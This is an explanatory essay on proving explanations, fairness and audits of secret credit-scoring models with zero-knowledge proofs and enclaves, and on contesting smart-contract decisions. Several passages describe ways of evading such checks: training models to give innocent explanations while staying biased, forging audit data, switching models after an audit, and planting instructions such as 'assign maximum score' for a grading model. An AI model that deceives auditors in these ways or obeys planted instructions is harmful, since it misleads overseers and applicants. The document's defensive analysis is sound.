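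**The weights *πᵢ* are right.** The prover checks the exponentials against an agreed table, as it does for other steps that are neither additions nor multiplications. It uses a second table to convert evenly spread random numbers into bell-shaped (Gaussian) ones.

**The outputs come from the committed model.** To show this, the bank must prove one run of the model on the applicant's own file and one on each neighbour, or 301 runs for 300 neighbours. The same commitment covers every run, so the bank cannot refuse her with one model and explain the refusal with another.

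To show that the linear formula is the best fit, the bank finds *w* in the ordinary way, then proves only that no other answer is much better. The proof uses the duality gap, a standard tool in optimisation, because searching for the best *w* inside a circuit would be slow.

A problem with one coefficient shows how the gap works. Suppose the bank has to minimise ½(*w* − 3)² + |*w*|. A second, "dual" formula, 3*v* − ½*v*², never exceeds the first as long as *v* is between −1 and 1. If the bank submits *w* = 2 and *v* = 1, both formulas equal 2.5. The first can never fall below the second, so the verifier can confirm that 2.5 is the minimum without searching for it. If the bank submits *w* = 1, the first formula gives 3, but no permitted *v* raises the second above 2.5, so the gap is at least 0.5 and the proof fails.

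Because circuits round numbers, the gap will rarely be exactly zero. Yadav and colleagues accept a gap of up to 0.001. In the one-coefficient example, any *w* between about 1.96 and 2.04 would pass. This tolerance is small, but it could sometimes determine which of two nearly equal features is listed.

The proof itself leaks nothing more about the weights, but the explanation can still help someone copy the model.

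### Explaining a refusal far from the cut-off

LIME can fail to explain a refusal when the bank refused the applicant by a wide margin. If the model also refuses all the neighbours, there is no difference in outcomes for the linear formula to describe.

The toy applicant, with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, scores 0 when she needs 1. Suppose LIME runs on the bank's decisions rather than its scores, and creates neighbours by changing each of her figures by at most 0.2. The best neighbour has an income of 4.2 and a debt of 2.8, which gives a score of exactly 1. Practically every other neighbour is refused, so LIME's explanation would give her almost no information.

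A variant called BorderLIME first looks for a nearby file that the model approves, then runs LIME around that file. Earlier researchers searched in growing rings around the applicant, but that takes many runs of the model, and each run needs a proof. Yadav and colleagues instead choose a few random directions, take equal steps along each until the decision changes, and keep the closest approved file they find.

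In the toy model, with steps of 0.1, the decision flips after five steps of raising income or four steps of cutting debt. BorderLIME would therefore explain the model around an income of 4 and a debt of 2.6. Some files near that point get the loan and others do not, so the linear formula can capture each feature's effect.

The size of the step comes from the "stability radius", the distance within which the model's decision stays the same for every realistic file. In the experiments, the researchers approximated it by trying six values from 0.01 to 0.15 and keeping the smallest that led to a file with the opposite decision for each of the 50 test inputs. BorderLIME also describes the model around a file that is not the applicant's. Because the search tries only a few random directions among 20 or so features, it can easily miss a file with the opposite decision that is closer to the applicant's.

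### What the proofs cost

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets often used in fairness research: Adult (income, 14 features), Credit (credit-card defaults, 23 features) and German Credit (20 features). They used neural networks with two layers of 16 hidden units each, and random forests in which five or six decision trees vote on the result. Each explanation used 300 neighbours and listed five features. To make the networks fit into a circuit, they rounded the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

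The proofs ran on a server with 64 CPUs, 256 GB of memory and no GPU. The figures below are for the version the researchers consider most practical, which samples neighbours from a Gaussian distribution and weights them equally.

| | LIME, network | BorderLIME, network | LIME, forest | BorderLIME, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 1.17 min | 4.85 min | 2.02 min | 8.46 min |
| Time to check | 0.11 s | 0.30 s | 0.14 s | 0.44 s |
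| Proof size | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB | 16.2 KB | 17.25 KB |

An applicant could check such a proof on a phone and store it in an email. Generating the proof takes more computation, which the bank would have to do. If the bank refused 10,000 people a day and proved a LIME explanation for each, the proofs would take 10,000 × 1.17 minutes, or 195 machine-hours, which would require nine of these servers running around the clock. BorderLIME would take about 808 hours and 34 servers. A large bank could afford either. If it generated proofs only on request and one refused applicant in twenty asked, a single server would finish the day's LIME proofs in under ten hours.

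For larger models, proving the model's outputs on the neighbours takes the most time. In a separate test on the Credit data, Yadav and colleagues timed the parts of the proof for networks of different depths. With two layers, proving the outputs took 42 seconds and checking the LASSO fit took 60. With 40 layers, proving the outputs took 319 seconds and checking the LASSO fit took 62. The researchers expect their system to speed up as others find faster ways to prove a model's output.

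Some of the faster methods offer a looser guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the protection against substituted models holds on average over a given range of models and queries. That may be enough for a customer who sends thousands of requests, but it is less useful to an applicant who has only one refusal to check.

The approach would be harder to use with a language model. At the 6.4 cents per proof that Solberg reports for Sable, proving 301 runs would cost about $19 per refusal. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so the proofs from about 63 explained decisions would be enough to reveal the model's weights.

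### What a valid proof leaves open

ExpProof proves that the bank followed LIME's recipe, but the recipe can still give a poor account of the model. The researchers measured this by comparing the linear formula's predictions with the model's on 1,000 files near each test input. Agreement improved in every case when they increased the number of neighbours from 300 to 5,000. But the proofs in the table used 300, and each extra neighbour adds another run of the model to prove. If proving time grew in proportion, proving the outputs of even the two-layer network for 5,000 neighbours would take about 12 minutes instead of 42 seconds. Long proving times therefore push the bank towards less faithful explanations.

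Explanations of this kind are also unstable. Leonelli notes that a slight change to a file can produce a very different explanation even when the decision stays the same. With ExpProof, an applicant who asked twice and sent a different random number each time could receive two different lists of features, both with valid proofs.

Yadav and colleagues assume that somebody has set LIME's parameters honestly. Committing to them forces the bank to choose once, for everyone, before it sees any files. This greatly reduces the discretion that worries Bordt and colleagues, because the bank can no longer tailor its method to an awkward applicant. It could still choose settings that tend to hide the effect of postcodes. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing the method and its settings, though it would have to pick from several defensible options.

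The proof does not help the applicant understand the explanation either. From a LIME explanation, she might learn that debt counted against her with a coefficient of −0.4 and income counted for her with 0.2, but not how much debt to repay or whether the bank has recorded her debt correctly. In a European court, the bank would also struggle to argue that a linear approximation of its model is the procedure it "actually applied".

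The proof still helps her if the explanation looks absurd. Without the proof, she cannot tell whether the bank made the explanation up, took it from another model or reported a real oddity in the model that refused her. A valid proof rules out the first two possibilities. The bank then cannot disown the explanation, and an ombudsperson or court can ask the bank to account for it.

### Would a proof of training help?

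Nothing in ExpProof prevents the deception that Slack and colleagues demonstrated. Yadav and colleagues concede that an owner can train a model to produce innocent explanations while its decisions stay biased. The owner usually does this by adding a term to the training objective, so that training minimises

prediction error + *λ* × (importance of postcode in the explanations)

where a larger *λ* hides the postcode more thoroughly. ExpProof would then faithfully prove the misleading explanations. The researchers reply that the remedy is a zero-knowledge proof of training, which others have studied and which they leave outside the scope of their paper.

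A proof of training shows that a committed model came from running a stated training program on a committed dataset. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first such proof for XGBoost, which builds a model from many decision trees. This is useful for lending because XGBoost is among the most effective methods for data in tables, such as credit files. Under the definition in *ZKBoost*, anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the training program derives from it, and the proof leaks nothing about either beyond the commitments. The bank would need only one proof for each version of its model, so it could accept much more computation for that proof than for an explanation.

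If the stated program minimises only prediction error, the proof excludes the extra term. The bank could still get the same result in other ways, such as adding invented records to the training data that resemble LIME's artificial neighbours and labelling them without regard to postcode. Ordinary training might then produce a model that discriminates among real applicants and looks neutral elsewhere. The proof would still be valid, because the definition requires only that the bank know the dataset, not that every record be real.

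The bank could also train a hundred models honestly and commit to the one with the most flattering explanations. The diabetes experiment by Bordt and colleagues suggests that this could work, since models that agreed on nearly all their predictions produced different explanations. To prevent this, someone outside the bank would have to fix the training settings and the source of randomness in advance.

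Earlier work on these proofs approached the same problem from the auditor's side. In a summary on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers write that an auditor with full access would inspect the dataset to see whether it is representative, check that the training objective and procedure do not lead to unfair results, and query the finished model. They add that companies do not want to give such access and usually pay the auditors themselves. A proof of training can replace much of the work of checking the procedure. It cannot show whether the data are representative, or whether they describe real people at all, so it can make up for the missing access only if someone independent also vouches for the data. A credit bureau that supplied the records could do this by signing a commitment to them.

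### Proving Shapley values

LIME is only one of the methods a bank might use, and banks may prefer Shapley values because of their stronger mathematical basis. For a model with *N* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*! × (*u*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *u*(*S*))

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features. For each set, *u* is the model's output given only those features, and the bracket at the end is the change in output from adding feature *i*.

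The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so the Credit data, with 23 features, has about 8.4 million. The two-layer network in the ExpProof tests took about 0.14 seconds per run. At that speed, proving the model's output for every set would take nearly two weeks for one applicant, so a practical system has to use a sample or find a shortcut.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) describes an explanation method that suits hidden models. Its system, Arc, uses secure multi-party computation to calculate explanations with Kernel-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets. Like LIME, Kernel-SHAP fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, but it leaves out the LASSO penalty, so an equation gives the best coefficients directly. The sampled sets are public and only the model's outputs are secret, so the servers can do most of the calculation publicly and combine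 the result with the secret outputs at the end. Kernel-SHAP needs no duality-gap check, but it does not shorten the list of features as LASSO does.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) addresses the accuracy of the explanation with VeriSHAP, a method that calculates a neural network's exact Shapley values using existing techniques for verifying how networks behave. If the calculation takes too long, VeriSHAP can stop early and give a range that is certain to contain the true value. This is better than a LIME proof in one respect, because the result describes the model itself rather than an imitation of it. However, VeriSHAP does not hide the model, so whoever runs it needs the weights. Exact values also would not settle the dispute about reference populations, because the values depend on which population is used.

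Two systems from 2026 do prove Shapley values in zero knowledge, but they use them to divide a payment among the people or firms that supplied training data. In an example from *ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a group of hospitals sells patient data for $1 million, and the marketplace operator quietly moves 5% of the money from a small rural hospital to a large client. The rural hospital cannot recalculate its share because privacy rules prevent it from seeing the other hospitals' records. With ZK-VALUE, everyone commits to their data, and the operator has to prove that the shares follow from it. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem.

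These proofs show how much a hospital's records contributed to a model, not which of a loan applicant's features led to a refusal. But the engineering is relevant, because Wang and colleagues made the proofs practical by changing what they calculate. The standard method compares every training record with every test record and ranks the distances, which takes a lot of computation to prove. Wang and colleagues instead sort similar records into buckets and count them. Proofs then take seconds to minutes, 12.6 to 68.1 times faster than specialised proofs of the older methods, and anyone can check one in under 4.6 seconds. On a common accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the results stayed within 0.033 of the standard method's. ExpProof makes a similar compromise by giving all neighbours equal weight. In both cases, the proof covers a calculation that the designers chose partly because it is easy to prove.

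### Proving a counterfactual

A counterfactual, which the Court of Justice has suggested for credit profiles, may suit the applicant better than any of these. The bank could prove one with two ordinary proofs of inference from the same committed model. In the toy case, one proof would show that the model refuses an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, and the other that it approves one with the same income and a debt of 2.6. This takes two runs of the model instead of 301, and the counterfactual it proves is exactly true of the model.

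It would be much harder to prove that no smaller change would have worked, because the proof would have to cover every possible file closer to hers than the counterfactual. The bank could still choose which counterfactual to send. A regulator could limit that choice by requiring the bank to test a fixed list of changes, such as less debt, more income and a different postcode, and to prove each result.

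Other work on counterfactuals protects the person who asks. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a user retrieve the accepted file most similar to her own from an institution's database without revealing anything about her file to the institution. She can specify features that must stay the same, such as her age, without revealing which ones. This would help someone who wants to know where she stands before applying. Once she has been refused, the bank already has her file, and she needs to know whether to believe its answer. The privacy guarantee does not cover that, since it would hold even if the bank filled the database with invented files.

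### Models that need no separate explanation

Bordt and colleagues suggest that where the law demands a strong form of explanation, lenders should use models that people can read directly. Suppose the bank used a secret decision tree, and the applicant's file reached a refusal because her debt was above 2.5 and her income below 5. The bank could reveal those two conditions and prove that they are the path her file took through the committed tree. The applicant would learn the rule the bank applied to her, and the rest of the tree would stay hidden. She could dispute the debt figure or argue that the rule is unreasonable.

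This combination avoids most of the problems with LIME because it doesn't rely on an imitation of the model, which could be unfaithful, or on a random sample, which could vary. Each explanation would reveal one path through the tree, so applicants who pooled their letters could gradually reconstruct it. The bank might also lose some accuracy if a more complicated model would predict repayment better.

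A bank could still choose, from several equally accurate trees, the one whose rules sound most innocent. For example, it could pick a tree that splits on length of residence over one that splits on postcode. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this against a dishonest owner.

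## Can confidential audits replace explanations?

Even a proved explanation reveals something about the secret model to the applicant. The scoring company would reveal less if an auditor checked the model instead, or if the company proved to everyone that the model met an agreed standard. The applicant would not learn why the bank refused her, but she would know that it had applied the same acceptable rule to her as to everyone else.

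In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) made an early, detailed case for this approach. They argue that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that its decisions are fair.

### One rule for everyone

Publishing the code is not enough because few people can read it, and even experts struggle to predict from code alone how a program will behave. With machine learning, the code shows only how the model learned, because the decision rule comes from the data. Someone who understood the published rule could still wonder whether the organisation had used it in her case.

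The US Diversity Visa Lottery shows how serious this doubt can be. Each year the State Department grants up to 50,000 permanent resident visas, and a computer puts the applicants from each region of the world in random order. If the department published the program, outsiders who ran it would get a different order every time, so they could not tell whether an official had rerun the draw until a friend came out on top. Kroll and colleagues propose deriving all the random choices from a seed, a short number that nobody controls. Each applicant could write a number on her form, and the department would combine these with a number it had committed to beforehand to make the seed. An overseer could then replay the draw exactly. ExpProof chooses LIME's random neighbours in a similar way.

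An organisation can make three commitments instead of publishing its code. It commits to its decision rule (*A*) before it knows who will apply, perhaps by printing the commitment in a newspaper. For each decision, it commits to the person's data (*B*) and the outcome (*C*), and gives a zero-knowledge proof that applying *A* to *B* produces *C*. Anyone can check that *A* is the same for every applicant. Kroll and colleagues use "procedural regularity" to mean that the organisation fixed one rule in advance and applied it consistently. The organisation can also prove simple facts about the rule, such as that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were reversed.

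Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent rule can still be a bad one. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code. Suppose that employers in the bank's area underpay women. A formula that uses only income and debt will then refuse more women than men, even though it ignores sex and the bank applies it consistently. Somebody has to measure the results to find this out.

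### A fairness certificate for each applicant

Some researchers have built proofs about those results. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives each applicant a certificate of how fairly a secret neural network treats people like her. Yadav later led the work on ExpProof.

Their measure is local individual fairness. It separates the sensitive features in an applicant's file, such as race or sex, from the non-sensitive ones. The model *f* is *ε*-fair at her file *x\** if it makes the same decision for every file whose non-sensitive features lie within a distance *ε* of hers, whatever the sensitive features are. The certificate gives a value of *ε*, and a larger value counts as fairer.

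To calculate *ε*, the bank sets the sensitive features to one combination of values and finds the distance from the applicant's file to the nearest point where the decision changes. It repeats this for every combination and reports the smallest distance. The type of network that FairProof supports divides the space of possible files into regions, each with a simple linear rule. The search starts in the applicant's region and works outwards until it reaches a boundary between approval and refusal. The proof covers only the regions the search visits, because there are far too many to prove them all. It also replaces exact distances with slightly shorter ones that are easier to prove, so the true *ε* may be higher than the certified one, but not lower.

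On the German Credit data, generating a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average on an ordinary processor, and each certificate was 43.5 KB. The applicant can check her certificate against the bank's public commitment, so the bank cannot show her one for a fairer model than the one it committed to.

The toy credit model shows why our applicant cannot tell from the number whether the formula favours men. She scores 0 and needs 1. The formula ignores sex, and her file is about 0.28 units from the boundary, so her certificate shows 0.28. If the formula secretly gave men an extra half point, a man with her file would score 0.5 and still be refused, but he would be only 0.14 units from the boundary, so her certificate would show 0.14. An unbiased formula would also give 0.14 to an applicant closer to the pass mark.

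If men got two extra points, a man with her file would score 2 and get the loan, and the model would not be *ε*-fair at her file for any distance. The certificate is most useful here, because any positive value means that changing the listed sensitive features alone would not have reversed her refusal. No applicant could discover this about her own case without help. But the certificate covers only the features somebody has listed as sensitive, so a deduction for her postcode would not affect it unless postcode was on the list.

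### Fairness across all applicants

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) proves group fairness instead. One version, demographic parity, requires that the approval rates of two groups differ by no more than a public threshold *θ*. If *θ* is 5 percentage points and the bank approves 60% of men and 57% of women, it passes.

Their system is designed to stop two kinds of cheating. In data forging, the bank proves that its model is fair on a dataset it has chosen because the model looks fair there. In model switching, it uses one model for the audit and another for real applicants. OATH has three stages:

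1. The bank commits to its model and proves to an auditor that the approval gap on a test dataset is within the threshold.
2. When an applicant applies, the auditor receives a commitment to her file and to the bank's answer, so the bank cannot change either one later.
3. The auditor later has the bank prove, without revealing the files, that the gap among these real applicants is also within the threshold. It picks a random sample of the answers and has the bank prove that they came from the committed model.

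This adds about 0.23 seconds to the applicant's application, which she barely notices. The auditor can do the computationally heavy checking afterwards, and the number of answers it has to check stays roughly constant however many people apply. This later work averages 0.005 seconds per application for a simple linear model and 9.7 seconds for a network with 42.5 million parameters. Franzese and colleagues report that FairProof needs about four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters, although the two systems prove different things.

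The more recent *FairZK* (2025) reports proofs of fairness 96 to 161 times faster than OATH in the cases it compares, with both run on the same machine and proof software.

According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a study of weaknesses in such systems, the first stage of OATH is open to data forging if the bank chooses the test dataset. The check on real applicants makes OATH more robust than its predecessors, but it also requires the bank to ask for each applicant's sex or race and record it in their file.

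### Proofs on request

A regulator might want to ask a question that is not about fairness, or that nobody anticipated when the company built its model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, which lets an outsider choose the question after the company has committed to its model and training data.

The company first publishes commitments to its training data and finished weights, with a proof of training that links them. It takes its random choices from a public source, so it cannot choose the order of the training examples. The outsider then sends an audit function *F*, which can be any program that takes the hidden data and weights as inputs. The company runs it and returns the result with a proof, and the outsider learns nothing else about the data or weights. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, ZkAudit works on an image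 classifier and a recommendation model, and its uses include checking for copyrighted training data, detecting censorship and testing counterfactuals.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and cannot detect whether someone has tampered with the training data. The freedom to choose *F* also puts the company's confidential information at risk, because an audit function could return the model's first weight. The company has to inspect each request and refuse those that reveal too much, but it might also refuse those that would embarrass it. Someone with legal authority would have to settle disputes over these refusals.

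*Show Me You Comply* addresses the more practical question of how a company can make proofs part of its routine for developing and running models. Its framework, ZKMLOps, allows for proofs about data preparation, training, individual outputs and later monitoring, but Scaramuzza and colleagues found in their survey of the field that most research has concentrated on outputs. Before each audit, the company's engineers record what the audit is for, which model it covers, which proof system they have chosen and what weaknesses they have accepted. An auditor can review those choices years later.

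In the worked example, an auditing company asks a bank to show that its credit-risk scores come from the approved model. The bank commits to the model, and the regulator approves a set of test files. The bank then proves that the committed model produced a particular score from one of those files, and the audit returns "compliant" or "non compliant". For a 7,800-parameter network built for the German Credit data, the proof took 0.74 seconds to make and 0.15 seconds to check on a desktop computer.

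That is quick, but running the same model without a proof takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond. A company with a great many decisions could prove only a random sample of them. *Show Me You Comply* measured the average cost for a simple linear model:

| Share of decisions proved | Average time per decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 ms |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 ms |
| 1 in 100 | 5.7 ms |
| 1 in 10 | 59 ms |
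| All | 594 ms |

When one file in a thousand was sampled for proof, the German Credit network's average computation per file was lower than that of running the model without proofs. The test stream had only 300 files, so probably none were sampled. A bank's auditor could accept this risk over millions of decisions, but an applicant whose file was not sampled would have no proof about her own refusal.

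The bank could also switch models after the audit. *Show Me You Comply* calls this the deployment integrity gap and recommends closing it by attesting the running service or logging every input and output. A switch can have an honest motive. Kroll and colleagues report that many US jurisdictions have used updated voting software instead of the version inspectors had certified, because officials wanted new features or bug fixes.

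### Audits inside enclaves

An enclave lets an auditor run larger tests without the computation a proof requires. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, inside trusted hardware. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions, and an attestation shows outsiders which model was tested on which benchmark and that nobody altered the results. The auditor does not see the weights. If the developer does not see the questions, it cannot train the model to pass them. Users have to trust the hardware maker instead of the auditor's staff and computers, but the physical attacks of 2025 showed that trusted hardware can be compromised.

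Attestation works best for tests that both sides have agreed on. An auditor who notices something odd and wants to run a new test has to load a new program, and the developer will want to check that the program does not leak the weights from the enclave.

### A rubric that applicants may not see

Bicakci applies the same approach to decisions about individual people. In this design, a public funding agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals and keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret. The agency's reason differs from the scoring company's. Researchers who knew exactly what earned points could write for the model instead of proposing good science. Kroll and colleagues similarly defend secrecy in tax audits because tax cheats who knew the warning signs would avoid them.

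The model runs in an enclave, where it scores each part of the rubric, writes justifications, lists weaknesses and notes where it is uncertain. A human panel reads this output alongside the proposal and makes the final decision. The signed evidence bundle for each proposal goes to an independent auditor or appeals board.

A rejected applicant receives a score report, but Bicakci does not specify whether it includes the written justifications or only the scores. If she appeals over a procedural error, such as a wrong rubric or an altered score, the board can use the bundle to give her a reliable answer.

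The design also lets her contest a mistaken accusation of cheating. Before scoring, the agency's software looks for hidden instructions to the model, such as "assign maximum score", and flags them in a report that goes into the bundle. A computer scientist who wants to study such attacks might quote these phrases in her proposal. If the software flagged her as a cheat, the board could see both the flag and the original text.

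The substance is much harder for her to dispute. She cannot argue that the rubric undervalues fieldwork if she has never seen it. The bundle contains only a hash of the rubric, so the board can confirm that the agency used version 3, but it cannot judge whether version 3 is reasonable unless the agency also shows the board the text. The model's justifications would give the applicant something to dispute, but the attestation proves only that the model wrote them, not that they describe how it reached the scores. The bundle also does not cover the reasoning of the panel, which made the decision.

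Score reports also weaken the case for secrecy. Bicakci expects applicants to learn about the rubric only by studying which proposals win funding, but a university that collected its researchers' score reports would learn much more. The agency might do better to publish its criteria and hide only the exact weights and the instructions to the model. Applicants could then argue about what the agency values, but would still find it hard to tailor their proposals to the model.

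### What an audit says about one person

Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply to the bank. It approves 3,000 of the men and 2,850 of the women, a gap of three percentage points, and passes an OATH audit with a five-point threshold. Our applicant is one of the 2,150 women it refused, and the bank has recorded her debt as 3 when it is really 2. Correcting the mistake would raise the women's approval rate from 57% to 57.02%. The bank would pass either way, so the audit cannot help her find the error. If the auditor checked 300 of the 10,000 answers, there is only a 3% chance that it checked hers. Even if it did, it would only have confirmed that the committed model refused a person with a debt of 3.

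Individual complaints have the opposite weakness. Kroll and colleagues point out that people who review only their own decisions cannot detect discrimination, because that requires comparing decisions across people. They also won't report a broken rule that worked in their favour. If a bank employee secretly approved his friends' applications, none of them would appeal. Audits and explanations therefore reveal different kinds of wrongdoing, and a bank that offers only one leaves hidden what the other would reveal.

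FairProof partly fills this gap because its certificate is about one applicant. But the certificate shows only whether the sensitive features could have changed her result, not which data the bank used or what she could do about the refusal. Neither this certificate nor a group audit would meet the European duty to explain the decision to her.

### Faults that nobody thought to test for

A proof of fairness covers only the measure chosen in advance, and that choice can decide the result. If 60% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants would repay, a perfect model would approve exactly those people and fail demographic parity by ten percentage points. It would pass equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay. OATH can handle either measure, so a bank free to choose could pick the one its model passes.

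A model can also pass a test on each sensitive feature and still treat a combination of them badly. Take 400 applicants, with 100 in each group:

| | Approved men | Approved women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70 | 50 | 120 of 200 |
| Black | 50 | 70 | 120 of 200 |

The approval rate is 60% for men, women, white people and Black people alike. A proof of parity by sex and another by race would both be valid, although white women and Black men are approved much less often than white men and Black women. An auditor who saw the data might notice this pattern, but the proofs don't reveal the data.

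This is part of a wider dispute about how much access auditors need. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine the weights and internal calculations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for white-box access, which lets auditors attack a model more effectively, study its internal workings and retrain it to see what it can do.

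*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any type of model, carries fewer risks for the owner, and gives results that reflect how the system really behaves. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough. The paper leaves open when auditors need more.

The need is greatest when an auditor finds a problem and has to explain it. Kroll and colleagues describe a study of online advertising in which changing a user's stated gender changed how often they saw ads for high-paying jobs. The researchers could show that gender caused the difference but not how, because they saw only the outputs. Franzese and colleagues add that a company caught this way can dismiss the result as an overlooked bug.

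Zero-knowledge proofs fall between black-box and white-box access. They can prove facts about the weights that querying cannot, but Franzese and colleagues describe them as giving white-box access only for "a set of pre-specified operations". ZkAudit relaxes this by letting the auditor write new questions later. The auditor still has to know what to ask, whereas someone reading the toy formula would notice a deduction for postcode without looking for it. In a large network, no single weight would stand out like that, so even full access would require skilled investigation.

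### Opening the model to a court

Defenders of confidential audits can reply that the scoring company can keep its model secret from the public and still let some people inspect it. The company could publish commitments and proofs, let an accredited auditor examine the weights under a duty of confidentiality, and show the whole model to a court if a dispute required it. European law already handles disputed trade secrets in much this way.

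Kroll and colleagues intend their cryptographic evidence to make later review more effective, not to replace it. A judge who orders a bank to hand over its model normally has to take the bank's word that this is the model it used. If the bank committed to the model beforehand, the judge can check. If the bank refuses to open its commitment or claims to have lost the key, a court could infer that the evidence was unfavourable, as US courts already do when a party destroys evidence.

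They also argue that a court can judge fairly even if some people are not allowed to see everything, because courts already work with sealed juvenile records, restrictions on classified material and rules that exclude certain evidence. A judge who does not understand software can appoint a technical expert, and each side can bring its own experts to test the program.

Confidential audits answer the objection about access well. A court or regulator with the committed model, the applicant's file and a competent expert could find faults that no prepared proof covers, and the scoring company's competitors would learn nothing. The applicant would still have to trust the people doing the audit, but they are not the ones who refused her.

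It is less convincing as a reason to give her no explanation. Somebody has to decide which of the 2,150 refused women deserves an investigation, and no court will open a model for each of them. An applicant who has only a certificate of fairness cannot say what she thinks went wrong. If the bank's letter gives the debt figure behind the refusal, she can point out any error in it herself, and the court may not need to open the model.

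## How can a decision be challenged when no one can alter the execution?

If a smart contract refused the applicant a loan because of a wrong debt figure, nobody at the bank can edit the refusal. But the refusal does her little harm once a later entry in the ledger replaces it. To contest the decision successfully, she needs somebody to override its effect, which can be possible even when nobody can alter the computation behind it.

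The first transaction, *t₁*, gave her debt as 3 instead of 2 and produced a state *s₁* in which the contract lists her as refused. That step is permanent, but the network can apply its fixed rule *δ* to a second transaction, *t₂*, with the correct debt. In the new state, *s₂* = *δ*(*s₁*, *t₂*), she scores 3 and gets the loan. The ledger then shows a refusal followed by an approval, much as a bank statement shows a mistaken charge followed by a refund.

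This works only if the contract's author wrote a function that accepts corrections. Without one, the bank can still lend to her from an ordinary account and ignore the contract. Some effects are harder to undo. If the seller of a house gave up waiting for her, a late approval will not get the house back. If another lender's contract has already used the refusal to raise her interest rate, somebody has to correct that contract too.

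### Delays, appeals, repayments and keys

Developers have several ways to keep a result open to challenge, and each gives power back to different people.

A contract can delay its decisions for a set period before they take effect. If a lending contract is about to sell a borrower's collateral because it received a wrong price, a week's delay gives her time to object. The contract must also name somebody who can cancel the sale, because the delay alone does not let anyone stop it. A delay does not help an applicant who has been refused a loan, since she is already without the money, and it also holds up correct decisions.

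A smart contract's author can name an account whose rulings the contract will carry out. Whoever controls that account decides the appeal, which might be an ombudsperson or a second contract that counts jurors' votes. An ordinary court cannot send instructions to a smart contract itself, but it can order someone who has that ability to send them.

A compensating transaction leaves the contract alone and repairs the damage with a new payment. Whoever has the money, which in the loan case is the bank, decides whether to pay and needs no permission from the network. The remedy fails if all the money is locked inside the contract, or if the applicant lost something that money cannot replace.

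Upgrade and pause keys are the most powerful tools. Developers often split a contract into a front part with a fixed address and a back part that contains the rules. The holder of the upgrade key can point the front part to new rules. A pause key stops the contract from making further decisions, which limits the damage from a faulty rule but doesn't reverse earlier refusals. The bank might hold these keys, or five people might hold one each, with any three able to act together.

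An applicant has reason to be wary of an upgrade key. The bank could use it to fix a faulty rule, but also to raise the cut-off overnight or cancel an approval. She is better off with an appeal account that someone other than the bank controls and that can only correct individual results. If the contract does need an upgrade key, a delay before new rules take effect at least lets outsiders read them first.

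### How Ethereum reversed a theft

In 2016, the Ethereum network overrode The DAO, a program in which none of these tools worked. The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and were to vote on which projects to fund. The fund held about 14% of all ether.

On 17 June, an attacker exploited a mistake in the order of two steps in the contract's code, which every computer on the network executed correctly. In simplified form, when an investor withdrew her balance of 10 ether, the contract sent the money before setting the balance to zero. The attacker withdrew to a program that started another withdrawal as soon as the money arrived. The contract still showed a balance of 10, so it paid again, and the cycle repeated until the attacker had taken about 3.6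 million ether, then worth over $50 million.

The fund's rules happened to lock the stolen ether in a new account for about four weeks. During that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a version of the network's software with a one-off exception. At a certain point in the ledger, it would move the fund's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could withdraw their share. Most miners adopted it on 20 July. In an informal poll beforehand, about 87% of votes, weighted by holdings, were in favour, but the holders of only about 5% of all ether took part.

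Ethereum's ledger still contains the entries that record the theft. The developers cancelled the theft's effect without changing the past computation. Some users objected that a network that makes exceptions is no longer neutral, and kept running the old software. Their version survives as Ethereum Classic, a separate network with its own currency, where the attacker kept the money.

Even an "unstoppable" program can be overruled if enough of the people who run the network agree. But the people who regained power were developers, miners and large holders, and they used it because so much of the currency was at stake. No network will split in two over one refused loan, so an ordinary applicant needs a way to appeal that the developers built in advance.

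### An appeal against a proved classifier

In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) propose such an appeal for a program that grants carbon credits. An oracle is a service that supplies a smart contract with facts about the outside world, in this case whether a landowner who receives credits for planting trees still has the trees.

An environmental organisation provides a classifier, a model that compares a new satellite image of the land with the last approved one. The process works as follows:

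1. The landowner submits a dated image that a trusted source has signed. The contract checks the signature and records a hash of the image.
2. The organisation runs the classifier, which produces a similarity score, and generates a proof that it ran correctly.
3. The contract verifies the proof. If the score is high enough, the landowner can claim credits in proportion to the area of the land.
4. If the landowner or a supervisory body disagrees with the score, either can appeal to a jury.
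5. The jurors can ask the organisation for an explanation of the score, with its own proof.
6. The jurors vote. If enough of them take part and the majority supports the landowner, the contract issues the credits.

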